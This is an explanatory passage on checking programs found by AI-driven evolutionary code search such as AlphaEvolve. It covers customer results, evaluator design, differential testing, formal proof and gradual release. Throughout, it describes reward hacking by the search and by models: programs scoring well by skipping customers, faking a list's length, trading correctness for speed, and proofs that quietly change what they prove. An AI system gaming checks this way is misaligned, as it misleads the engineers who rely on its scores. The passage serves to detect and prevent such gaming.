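Each candidate had to compile and pass the unit tests, and the system also used automatic code analysis and a review by a language model. To measure speed, Borra, Yang and colleagues replayed real production traffic in an isolated copy of the system. They acknowledge that code analysis and model reviews are incomplete checks of equivalence. The edit to the last function shows how a difference can go undetected. Java's pattern-based replacement treats characters such as a full stop as special and plain replacement doesn't, so a unit test whose search text contains none of those characters would not reveal the difference.

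Borra, Yang and colleagues don't report putting the new functions into service, or how much faster the whole application would become.

### Klarna, JetBrains and other customers

The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines. In a statement that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius published in Google Cloud's announcement, Klarna's engineers report that the search tried nearly 6,000 candidates over three weeks, and that they doubled training throughput and improved the model's quality. The baseline was presumably the existing pipeline, but the statement doesn't describe the baseline or the hardware.

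Klarna's engineers mention "deep architectural rewrites". If these changed the structure of the model, the old and new versions would give different predictions, so Klarna would have to compare the quality of the predictions on held-out data instead of testing for identical outputs. The engineers say that the work met strict requirements for reproducibility, but not which data or measure of quality they used.

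*How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026), published by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, describes work on a B-tree, a data structure that the company's development tools use to index a project's code. Engineers had already optimised it for years. Most searches of more than 50 rounds improved its score on an artificial benchmark by 15 to 20%, but this was the same benchmark that the search was optimising for. JetBrains used unit tests to check correctness.

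JetBrains then tried five candidates in the complete development tool, and two gave a statistically significant improvement. The best reduced indexing time for a sample project from 17.4 seconds to 16.6, or about 4.6%. Another candidate, which had also done well on the benchmark, took 17.5 seconds. The company had not yet checked whether users would benefit, and its engineers still decide what to release.

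Two articles overstated JetBrains' result when they repeated it. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius wrote that JetBrains had improved the performance of its development tools by "over 15-20%". InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* then attributed the 15 to 20% to code completion, a different feature. A reader of either article would expect at least three times the improvement JetBrains measured in the complete tool.

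Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, reported over 22% better forecasting accuracy and over 90% less running time in early testing on benchmark data. InfoQ repeated the figures without mentioning that they came from early tests on benchmark data.

The result from FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, is easier to interpret. AlphaEvolve improved warehouse routes by 10.4% over a method that the company had already optimised, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of staff travel a year. Google Cloud describes the new method as a readable set of rules, produced by several experiments with hundreds of candidates each. A computer can calculate a route's length and check that it visits every required shelf, so hidden errors are less likely than in most tasks. However, the published figures come from the company and its supplier.

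### Selection, failures and outside checks

As InfoQ notes, every performance figure in Google Cloud's announcement comes from Google or a customer, and there are no independent benchmarks. The announcement includes statements from 16 organisations, all favourable, but Google doesn't say how many customers tried AlphaEvolve and gave up, so the success rate is unknown. Sixteen successes would be a rate of 80% if 20 organisations had tried it, but only 4% if 400 had.

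The more detailed reports suggest that failures are common. Only two of JetBrains' five candidates helped in the complete tool, two of Magellan's searches for a faster rule fell short before a third succeeded, and the encryption team had to change what it was optimising. These are too few cases to give a general failure rate, and they come from teams that eventually had something to publish, so the rate among all users could well be higher.

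No independent team appears to have repeated any of these industrial results. Outside researchers have matched AlphaEvolve's scores on problems such as circle packing, where anyone can check the answer, but they don't have Borg's workloads or Klarna's training data. Publishing the code makes outside checks possible. An outside reader discovered Sakana AI's false speedups by examining its kernels.

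None of these companies reports finding a fault in an evolved program after release, or withdrawing one. Google has used the scheduling rule across its data centres for more than a year, which is some evidence that the rule has no serious fault. For most of the other programs, the reports don't give the length of time in service, and several describe tests done before any release.

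## What engineers decide before and during a search

JetBrains used AlphaEvolve to write and rank candidate versions of its B-tree code. The company's engineers chose the code to improve, built the benchmark and the tests, reviewed the results, and decided what to release.

Before a search starts, engineers have to choose the benchmark, the score, the constraints, the code that the model may edit, and when to stop. A mistake in any of these choices can affect every candidate, and reading the winning program may not reveal it.

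### Setting up the search

Software has to score every candidate without human help. For goals that people can judge only by looking, Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a formula to those choices. It advises against using a language model's grades directly, because they are slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

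The choice of metric can change which program a search selects. The advertising company WPP used AlphaEvolve to design models that predict how well a campaign will do. If 90 of 100 campaigns are ordinary and 10 are hits, a model that labels every campaign ordinary is 90% accurate but never finds a hit. WPP's *AlphaEvolve Pod* describes using the macro-average F1 score instead, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The same model would score 0.95 for ordinary campaigns and 0 for hits, or 0.47 overall. WPP found that searching with this metric produced models that generalised better.

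Designing a good score can also require knowledge of the business. In a statement published by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the retailer Coolblue describes scoring demand forecasts on both the first 7 days and the full 28, with a strict penalty for forecasting too little. Coolblue wanted to avoid running out of stock, and a standard error measure would have penalized low and high forecasts equally.

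Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables* recommends putting as many fixed rules as possible in the code that the model can't change. If a company allows only one machine-learning library, for example, the line that loads it belongs there. A candidate could still load another library in the editable part, so the evaluator should check for this too. The editable part can also be too small. If the model may only adjust one number in a formula, an ordinary tuning program will do the job with less computation.

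Engineers usually set a search to stop after a certain number of candidates. The first exercise in Google's beginner tutorial stops after 10, which is enough to see whether the parts work together. For real problems, Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends limits from about 100 candidates to several thousand. It advises pausing to revise the setup if the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 candidates, but gives no reason for that figure.

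### A missing constraint and its repair

Suppose a company wants a program that plans a van's route to 50 customers, and the evaluator scores each route as the negative of its length in kilometres. The engineer assumes the van will visit every customer, so the evaluator doesn't check this. The winning program leaves the van at the depot and scores 0, higher than any route that visits the customers.

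The engineer adds a penalty of 5 km for each missed customer. Staying at the depot now scores −250, while a complete route of 180 km scores −180. But one customer lives in a village that adds 12 km to the route. Skipping that customer shortens the route by 12 km and adds only a 5 km penalty, so the incomplete route scores −173, which is better than the complete route's score.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes this problem and recommends a much larger penalty. The engineer can calculate a large enough penalty here. If no customer lives more than 40 km from the depot, a separate trip to any missed customer adds at most 80 km. With a penalty above 80 km, adding a missed customer always improves the score, so the best possible route visits everyone.

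However, the search may not find the best possible route, and its highest-scoring program could still miss a customer. If the engineer also measures the number of missed customers, they can choose the highest-scoring program that misses nobody. One of the mathematicians studied by Bäuerle and colleagues similarly wanted the best score with no violations.

Weights also matter when a score combines several legitimate goals. Cheng and colleagues wanted a program that reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work, and that does the reordering quickly. Their score was

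0.95 × (share of work reused) + 0.05 × 1 / (1 + running time)

The paper calls this an equally weighted average, but the formula gives reuse 19 times the weight of speed. Cutting the running time from 3 seconds to 1 raises the score by only 0.0125, about as much as reusing another 1.3% of the work. The search follows the formula, so reviewers of the setup should check the formula as well as its description.

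### Partial credit for wrong programs

Google Cloud's documentation gives conflicting advice on how to score a wrong program. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends giving it a failure score, no matter how fast it runs. *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as 0.8 for passing four tests out of five, so that the search can distinguish a nearly correct program from one that is far from correct.

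Partial credit is risky if a program can make up for a failed test by running faster. Suppose the evaluator for the sorting function has five tests, one of which uses a long list, and measures speed on short lists. The table compares two ways of combining the test and timing results.

| Candidate | Share of tests passed | Speedup over the seed | Both added together | Speedup added only if all tests pass |
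|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge sort (seed) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Insertion sort | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Eight-item sorter | 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 0.8 |

The scores in the last column reward improvements to a nearly correct program, but a wrong program can never score higher than a correct one. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes a similar order. The evaluator first checks that the code is safe to run, then gives partial credit for functional tests, and measures performance only if the program is correct.

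Some problems are very hard to search without partial credit. One mathematician in the study wanted to slice a set of edges with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. Nearly every candidate needed the same number of cuts, so the scores gave the search no direction. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving credit to a set of five cuts that sliced almost all the edges. The mathematician replied that slicing 99% of the edges is very different from slicing them all. They discussed penalising each missed edge heavily, which would let the search try incomplete solutions but still favour complete ones.

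### How 11 mathematicians ran their searches

Bäuerle and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians for three months. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some were proficient in Python, while others rarely wrote code. They chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

Each participant had a 45-minute introduction to AlphaEvolve and was interviewed for 45 to 60 minutes after using it for three or four weeks. The researchers also collected messages from a discussion channel that participants shared with its developers, and logged the settings, evaluators and candidates from every experiment. Two researchers independently labelled recurring patterns in the interviews and messages, then resolved their differences.

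To set up an experiment, participants described the problem to an AI assistant in ordinary language. The assistant then wrote the problem statement, the seed program, the evaluator and code for drawing the results. Participants corrected this draft in conversation with the assistant.

Before starting a full search, they did a test run, which takes far less computing. The interface ran the program and the evaluator in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do little harm, and showed the scores and pictures. A test run can expose a crash or a score with the wrong sign. It is less likely to expose a missing constraint, because the seed is usually written to do the task properly. In the van example, the seed's route would probably include all 50 customers, so the map would look fine.

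A critique agent checked each setup for problems of this second kind. It was a language model whose instructions described exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues report that it was good at finding common exploits before the search began, but they don't say how many it found or missed.

Exploits remained common during the searches. In one exploit, a program created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Such a list could hold five items but report a length of 1,000, so an evaluator that relied on the reported length would miscount the items. Another participant said that a search that seemed to be doing well had often found an exploit.

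During a search, a dashboard showed how many programs AlphaEvolve had written, how many had run and how many had failed. It also showed the best score over time and how often the search had found a new best program. Participants checked these figures several times on the first day to make sure the search was working, then looked about once a day or less.

Participants paid most attention to the shape of the score curve. Tiny increases might be chance or rounding error, while a larger jump suggested a new strategy. Many also knew what score would be interesting. One hoped for a result near −0.5 and could see that the search was getting closer but would probably never reach it.

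Participants judged progress mostly by the score curve, the objects that the programs constructed, and pictures of those objects. They seldom judged it by reading the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. The dashboard could also produce short AI-written summaries of each program's strategy, which were vague but helped participants decide which programs to examine. Some participants let a search continue after a good result to see whether a simpler program would appear, or because they couldn't tell a new strategy from a lucky configuration.

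Participants typically started with short experiments, stopped them when they saw a problem, revised the setup and only later ran a search for several days. This left them with dozens of nearly identical experiments that they found hard to tell apart. One participant also said that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. If a correctness check disappears this way, later scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the evaluator under version control and reading every change to it.

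Bérczi (2026), one of the participants, describes this process in more detail in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*. He reports about ten searches on each of three problems, lasting from a few hours to two days. Between searches he closed loopholes, improved the test cases and revised the scores. To stop programs from relying on arbitrary labels, such as the numbering of points in a network, his evaluators usually relabelled each test case at random several times and used the worst score, or one close to it. He also used AI summaries of whole searches, which often had more than 5,000 candidates, to spot mistakes in his setup.

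The study can't show how much the test run, the critique agent or the dashboard helped, because no comparison group worked without them. It is a qualitative study by the interface's developers, who acknowledge that there is little evidence that some of their tools are effective. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so they could restart more freely than a company that pays for every search. They were also mathematicians, who can often check a finished object directly, while an engineer can't check a new sorting function that way.

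*EvoMaestro* (2026) describes another interface, which lets experts inspect a search at several levels of detail and redirect it towards particular ideas. In a comparison, 12 participants rated it easier to understand and use, and less mentally demanding. These ratings don't measure whether the interface helped them catch more faults.

### Test workloads, hints and restarts

Cheng and colleagues ran searches on ten computer systems problems. A search of 100 rounds took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. People took from a few hours to a few days to write the problem description and the evaluator, so the setup usually cost more than the search.

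They recommend varied test workloads and a separate validation set. One of the problems they studied was running jobs on spot instances, which are cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Programs evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on new patterns, and adding more patterns to the search reduced the problem. In the main experiment, the search used 30% of the recorded patterns, and the researchers reported results on the full set. That set presumably includes the 30%, so only part of it was held out from the search.

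The amount of feedback matters too. When the search received only the total cost, it reduced costs by 7.7%. Adding details of the five worst cases raised this to 13.0%, but a full breakdown of every case gave only 10.2%. Cheng and colleagues think that too much detail encourages overfitting.

Many systems researchers test candidates in a simulator because the real system is too slow or too large. *SIRIS* (2026) points out that the simulator's results determine both each design's score and which designs the search tries next. An error in the simulator can therefore mislead the whole search. *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026) calls building evaluators the main bottleneck and proposes having AI build the simulators and choose the test workloads. AI would then do part of the work that JetBrains' engineers kept for themselves. Engineers who try this should compare the simulator with the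 real system before trusting its scores.

Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* warns that most interesting problems need more than one search. Between searches, engineers can change the problem description, the editable code or the metrics. They can also give the model a hint. One search for a way to spread work across graphics processors stalled after 12 rounds. Cheng and colleagues then suggested a proportional method, and the score rose by 28%. After the Cloudcast search stalled, a hint about sharing routes raised its score by 48%.

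Hints can also lead to worse results. On transaction scheduling, a hint to group transactions into batches led to worse designs, and without it the search found a 30% faster rule. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting without hints and adding them only when progress stops. They also suggest starting from three to five different seed programs. On the table-reordering task, searches from a single seed never scored above 0.74, while varied seeds led to a score of 0.776.

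If engineers revise and restart a search because of a held-out test result, that test has become part of the search. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) requires a fresh held-out test after any such revision. Without one, the restart with the best held-out score may only have been lucky. A team that expects to restart several times should set aside enough data for several tests, or keep one set that nobody looks at until the end.

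### When the person in charge is not an expert

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They base this on their own experience and give no figures for the difference.

In one of their examples, telling the system how much improvement was possible was enough to get a better result. They were looking for small Nikodym sets in a square grid with q points on each side. In such a set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets roughly q log q points smaller than the full grid. The researchers then told it that a reduction of about q<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, without explaining how. AlphaEvolve immediately found reductions of that order and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction of about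 1,030,000 points instead of 94,000. A user who didn't know the literature would have had no reason to think the first result was poor.

Bérczi's work suggests that specialist knowledge of the exact problem isn't always essential. He is a geometer, and his three problems were partly outside his field, but as a professional mathematician he could read the literature and choose difficult test cases. He presents his results as conjectures for further study, which is a safer use than putting a program into service.

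The evidence from Georgiev and colleagues is about the quality of the results, and none of these studies measured whether experts catch more faults. They probably do, because the knowledge that helps them get good results also helps them find faults. An expert is more likely to know the unwritten requirements and to recognize implausibly good scores.

Engineers no longer need much expertise to set up a search, because a coding assistant with Google Cloud's add-on instructions can do most of the work and advise on whether a problem is suitable. If the assistant also writes the evaluator, the tests and the candidate programs may be based on the same misreading of the task, as can happen with CodeT.

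A company can reduce this risk by having someone who knows the work, such as a dispatcher in the van example, approve a plain-language version of the rules before the search starts. That person can also suggest wrong answers for an engineer to run through the evaluator. For the van, these might include an empty route, a route that skips the village and a route that lists one customer twice and leaves out another. If any of them scores better than a correct route, the evaluator needs another constraint.

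## Checking the winning program by comparison, proof and gradual release

Engineers can check a winning program without understanding how it works. They can compare its outputs with those of the program it replaces, prove that the two always agree, or release the new program gradually and watch for problems. A comparison covers only the inputs tested, while a proof covers every input but is practical for only some programs. Gradual release limits the damage if the program is wrong, but doesn't establish that it is correct.

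### Comparing the new program with the old one

In differential testing, an engineer runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. The old program supplies the expected answers, so software can generate the inputs, millions of them if the programs are fast. In *Finding Missed Code Size Optimizations in Compilers using LLMs*, Italiano and Cummins (2025) credit this method and random program generation with uncovering thousands of bugs in production compilers.

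Comparing a new program's behaviour with the original's also catches mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used thousands of generated inputs to check refactorings, which are edits meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. About 21% of the refactorings that did change behaviour passed the existing tests. The true share may be higher, since generated inputs also miss some differences. Such comparisons used to take a lot of manual work to set up, but *DIFUZZI* (2026) presents a public tool that automates much of it.

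For the sorting function, an engineer might use three kinds of input.

| Inputs | Examples | Faults they could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Lists of up to 10,000 random numbers | Wrong order on long lists, as with the eight-item sorter |
| Extreme | An empty list, equal items, the largest number allowed | Crashes and arithmetic overflow |
| Recorded | Customer lists from the past month | Two Smiths in the wrong order |

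The comparison has to include everything the rest of the software relies on. If it covers only the surnames in the output, it will miss two Smiths who have swapped places. Some programs have several acceptable outputs. Two route planners may return different routes of the same length, so the engineer has to check each route separately instead of requiring a match.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose the new program gives a wrong answer on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest failure rate that could plausibly produce a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

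(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound to a function that runs 100 million times a day.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong answers a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
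| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.3 |

The tests must be ones the search didn't use. Suppose a search produces 1,000 wrong programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, and the evaluator runs 300 tests on each. About 49 of them will pass every test by luck. The rule would put each survivor's failure rate below 1%, although it is exactly 1%, and the search may return one of them. Running 10,000 new tests on the winner would almost certainly expose its failures.

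The limit also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If one list in 10,000 contains two customers with the same surname, a million tests include only about 100 such lists. Passing every test then limits the failure rate on those lists to 3%, not 3 in a million. An engineer who cares about a rare kind of input should generate many examples of it and apply the rule to them separately. Recorded inputs can also miss cases. A month of customer lists, for example, may not include those that occur only at the end of the year.

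Random tests are weakest against someone who is trying to cause a failure. One version of quicksort, a common sorting method, takes the first item in the list, moves smaller items before it and larger ones after it, then repeats this on each part. It needs about 25 million comparisons to sort a million numbers in random order, but about 500 billion if the numbers are already sorted. Random tests will practically never produce a long sorted list, but an attacker can send one with every request. The outputs would all be correct, so comparing them with another version's would not reveal the problem unless the test also measured time.

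### Proving a short rewrite correct

An equivalence checker looks for an input on which two programs differ. If it proves that no such input exists, the programs agree on every input, including rare and hostile ones. LLVM's developers use a checker called Alive2 to examine small rewrites before adding them to the compiler.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, give the example of a function that limits a 32-bit whole number x to the range 0 to 255. The original code works as follows:

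1. Take the smaller of x and 255, treating x as an unsigned number (one that can't be negative).
2. If x is negative, return 0. Otherwise, return the result of step 1.

The shorter version does this:

1. Take the larger of x and 0.
2. Return the smaller of that number and 255.

If x is negative, both versions return 0. If x is zero or more, the larger of x and 0 is x, so both return the smaller of x and 255. Those two cases cover every input.

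Alive2 can compare the two programs without a person finding this argument. It turns both programs into a logical formula about the 32 bits of x and gives the formula to a solver, which searches for a value of x that would make the outputs differ and, in this case, shows that none exists.

If the shorter version did its two steps in the opposite order, still treating x as unsigned when comparing it with 255, it would return 255 for −1 instead of 0. The computer stores −1 as 32 ones, which is 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number. The smaller of that and 255 is 255, and the larger of 255 and 0 is still 255. Alive2 would reject this rewrite and report a counterexample such as −1.

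A computer could also test this function on all 4.3 billion possible inputs. Exhaustive testing is impossible for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs, but a solver can often still determine whether it is correct.

Xu, Xu and colleagues use a language model to propose rewrites and Alive2 to check them. Over eleven months, their system found 62 optimisations that LLVM had missed. LLVM's developers fixed 13 and confirmed another 28, but declined to act on three. Alive2 can show that a rewrite is correct, but developers still have to decide whether it is worth adding to the compiler.

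It is less clear whether counterexamples help a model correct its mistakes. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 feedback and a second attempt, it found an average of 7.4 of 25 known optimisations, up from 2.2. But the feedback included syntax errors, which are usually easier to fix. Slides from LLVM (2025) report that giving models Alive2's counterexamples did not work at all, and that just telling them to try again worked somewhat better.

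The slides propose keeping the structure of the model's answer and having a solver find the constants. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give a rewrite that would suit this approach:

((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57 = (x AND 94) XOR 53

XOR and AND operate on individual bits. A model might recognise that the shorter form is possible but write the wrong number at the end. A solver can find the value that works for every x, which is 53.

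Checkers can also help train a model before a search begins. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) describes training a small model with a reward based partly on Alive2's verdicts, so that it learns to produce correct rewrites more often.

### When the rewrite is only part of the program

Proving one rewrite correct is easier than proving a compiler change correct, because the change may affect any program that someone compiles. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* combines proof with sampling. The researchers started with 270 short test programs and made 18,673 variants, for example by replacing a constant with an extreme value. They compiled the variants with each agent's modified compiler and used Alive2 to compare the code before and after. Each comparison covers every input to one variant, but the variants are only a sample of possible programs.

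With GPT 5.4, 63% of attempts produced no incorrect or slower code on any variant. A compiler change could meet this standard by leaving a variant unchanged, so some of these attempts may not have been useful optimisations. Only 19% passed LLVM's own regression tests, which compare the text of the output and can reject correct code that looks different.

In one task, the program added eight copies of a one-bit number. The answer is always 0, because the sum is even and one-bit arithmetic keeps only the last bit. An agent's compiler returned 0 immediately. LLVM's test rejected this because it checked for a longer calculation, and LLVM later adopted the researchers' fix.

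The variants also exposed incorrect code from GPT 5.4 on 5 of the 19 tasks, from Gemini 3 Flash on 4 and from GPT 5.4 mini on 7. They exposed none in Claude Sonnet 4.6's code or the human developers' changes.

### Loops, floating-point numbers and threads

Alive2 checks a loop by copying out its steps a fixed number of times. With enough copies for eight items, it could prove that the eight-item sorter matches merge sort on lists of up to eight items, but the proof would not cover longer lists. More copies make the formula larger and eventually too hard to solve.

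Even code without loops can be too hard to verify. For whole numbers x and y, dividing x by y, discarding the remainder and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 could not prove this for 32-bit numbers in two hours, because its solver has to represent multiplication and division as very large circuits of individual bits.

In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved it in under six minutes. Their system, Trivet, has a language model write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mistake by the model wastes time, but Lean won't accept an invalid proof. Trivet also rejects any proof that leaves a gap, adds an assumption or changes the statement to be proved, since the model could otherwise succeed by proving something easier.

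Trivet can handle some loops by induction. In one example, the original program divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The new program divides n by a × b in one step. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original divides 100 by 3 to get 33, then subtracts 4 eight times. The new program divides 100 by 12 and also gets 8.

To prove that this always works, the model has to find a quantity that stays the same throughout the loop. Here it is the number of subtractions already made plus the number still possible:

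| Number left | Subtractions made | Subtractions still possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 29 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 25 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| … | … | … | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Each pass adds one to the second column and subtracts one from the third, so the total stays the same. If the total equals the new program's answer at the start, it still equals that answer at the end, however many passes there are.

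Liao, Xu and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 rewrites from LLVM. It proved all 74 valid ones correct and found counterexamples for 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Valid rewrites without loops took about 11 minutes on average, while Alive2 took under a second on the easiest ones. Loop proofs typically took 25 to 30 minutes. The original loops all had a simple form, and the rewritten versions had no loops. Proving that insertion sort matches merge sort is a different kind of problem, because both programs contain loops, and those loops work differently.

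Trivet doesn't yet cover floating-point numbers, which computers use for most scientific calculations. These numbers are rounded, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, because 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 is rounded to 10<sup>16</sup>. Rearranged as 10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup> + 1, it gives 1. Kernels that reorder additions for speed therefore aren't strictly equivalent to the originals. The engineer has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, then prove that the error stays within that limit, which is usually much harder than proving equality.

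Short floating-point rewrites are easier to check formally. LPG, an earlier tool by Liao and colleagues, turns a single rewrite into a general rule and formally checks that rule. It succeeded on 12 of 16 floating-point rewrites, 4 of 5 that involved memory and 74 of 81 that involved only whole numbers.

A program that uses several threads, or streams of work running at once, may give the right answer when their steps run in one order and a wrong answer in another, even with the same input. Two threads with 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and each test run tries only one. Passing the tests on one computer is weak evidence that the program will work on a computer with different timing, so the 3/n rule may be badly misleading when engineers move a program to new hardware. A proof has to cover every possible order or show that the threads can't interfere with each other.

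### Proving the right property

A proof guarantees only the property it proves. If engineers prove only that a sorting function always returns its output in order, the function could still return an empty list, as GenProg's did. If they also prove that it keeps every item, it could still swap the two Smiths.

Another limit of compiler proofs is that Alive2 requires the new program to match the old one only where the old one's behaviour is defined. LLVM leaves the result of some operations, such as dividing by zero, undefined. Software that depends on what the old program did in such a case may stop working after a rewrite that Alive2 has proved correct.

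Proving a narrower property can still be useful. The Rust compiler checks most code for memory errors, but programmers can bypass some of these checks by marking code as unsafe. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, tells agents not to use unsafe code, even though this may make the program slower. The compiler can then rule out many dangerous memory errors in the agents' code, but not wrong answers.

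Georgiev and colleagues combined proof with simpler checks in their work on Kakeya sets, which mathematicians want to make as small as possible. One of AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional constructions is for grids with p points on each side, where p is a prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think's formula for its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, and counting the points in the construction also gives 53. The mathematicians made the same comparison for several primes. The matches gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof, since a mistake in it would probably have produced a wrong formula.

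For certainty, the researchers relied on AlphaProof's version of the proof in Lean. This version was possible only because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it required. The Lean proof covers infinitely many grid sizes, which counting cannot do, but it does not show that the construction is the smallest possible.

The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof. It used elliptic curves and gave only an approximate formula for the size, so the mathematicians could not check it by counting points either. They had only their own reading to rely on for this proof and the five-dimensional one, which were the hardest.

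### One checked patch at a time

When a full proof is impractical, engineers can divide the work into smaller changes and check each one. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* (Bader, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this, developed at Heidelberg University and elsewhere. The researchers applied it to VieCut, a program they had already spent years making fast. VieCut finds the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two.

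An AI agent works on VieCut one idea at a time. It predicts how a change will affect the running time, makes the change and records it as a separate commit, which engineers can inspect or reverse. It then checks a list of conditions that should hold while the program runs, and measures the speed on 53 networks. The agent can rewrite any part of VieCut, but it can't alter the benchmark, the input data or the method for measuring speed.

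The agent keeps a change only if VieCut finishes on every network, finds a cut of the same size as the original, and runs faster on average. It tried 44 changes using Claude Opus 5 and kept 23, at a cost of about $350. On real-world networks, the final program was 1.28 times as fast as the original with one thread and 1.63 times as fast with 32. On artificial networks designed to be difficult, it was 6.26 times as fast with one thread and 127 times as fast with 32.

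One of the largest gains came when the agent replaced a queue whose size depended on the weight of the cut with one whose size depends on the number of points. On a network with 8,000 points but a very high cut weight, the old queue took up about 200 gigabytes. The change reduced the running time from 215 seconds to 3.5.

A reviewer can check the change of queue without verifying all of VieCut again, because the original algorithm works with either queue. The choice affects only the order in which the algorithm examines the network. Another change gave each thread its own part of the data to write to, so two threads could never change the same entry. Testing alone could not have ruled out this kind of interference.

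A person read all 23 accepted changes and checked that they were correct. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering* describes the matching results on the 53 networks as "validation, not proof". Even if those networks were a random sample and the agent hadn't used them to choose its changes, the 3/n rule would only put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The researchers haven't yet measured speed on networks that the agent didn't use for tuning.

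Separate commits make faults easier to find. If VieCut later gives a wrong answer, an engineer can test the version halfway through the 23 changes to see which half introduced the fault, then repeat the test within that half. Five tests are enough to identify the change, and the engineer may be able to undo it while keeping the others.

Engineers could do something similar with a program from evolutionary search by comparing each ancestor with the next. Pelleriti and colleagues found that winning programs were usually only four to six steps from the seed, so there may be few comparisons to make. But the steps can be large, and a search doesn't require a clear reason for each one.

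In November 2026, Heidelberg University released a version of VieCut developed with this method and reported that it was 8.9 times as fast with identical results. It also released a faster version of KaHIP, which divides networks into balanced parts. KaHIP looks for good answers that aren't guaranteed to be the best, so the university reports "unchanged quality", a looser standard than identical results. Users who need the same division every time would have to check for that separately.

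### Releasing the program gradually

A program that passes every earlier check may still fail in service, where it runs on new inputs and different hardware, alongside other software. Engineers therefore often begin with a canary release, which sends a small share of the work to the new program and leaves the rest with the old one. If the new program causes errors or delays, they return to the old one (a rollback).

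Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and the new program gets one in 10,000 wrong. A full release would produce about 1,000 wrong answers on the first day. A canary release that sends 1% of requests to the new program would produce about 10, which may be enough for engineers to notice the problem.

Rarer faults take longer to appear. If the program gets one request in a million wrong, the canary has about a 10% chance of hitting the fault on a given day. By the 3/n rule, it would need to handle 3 million requests for a 95% chance, which would take 30 days. Engineers can shorten this by sending it more requests, but any failure would then affect more users.

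Engineers also need a way to notice wrong answers. Monitoring software can easily detect crashes and slow responses, but a list with two Smiths in the wrong order looks normal. One solution is differential testing on live inputs, which means running both programs on every request, giving users the old program's answer and recording any differences. This puts no users at risk, but it roughly doubles the computing needed for that part of the service.

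Google combines several of these checks in ECO, a system that uses a language model to make code in its data centres more efficient. According to *ECO* (2025), a model reviews each edit, and then the engineers responsible for that code must approve it. If an edit causes problems after release, Google's monitoring tools can reverse it automatically. Engineers also receive alerts when important functions slow down.

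*ECO* reports such problems for fewer than 0.5% of its changes. This low rate is encouraging, but it includes only the problems that Google noticed. Programs found by a long search may also differ more from the code they replace, so their rate could be higher.

A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one has done. If a faulty sorting function puts customer records in the wrong order and other software saves them that way, engineers must find and repair those records. If the new program stores data in a different format, the old one may not be able to read it. Engineers should test the rollback before the release and back up any data the new program can change. A chip can't be rolled back after manufacture, so designers have to verify a circuit such as AlphaEvolve's beforehand.

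## How well people review code they did not expect

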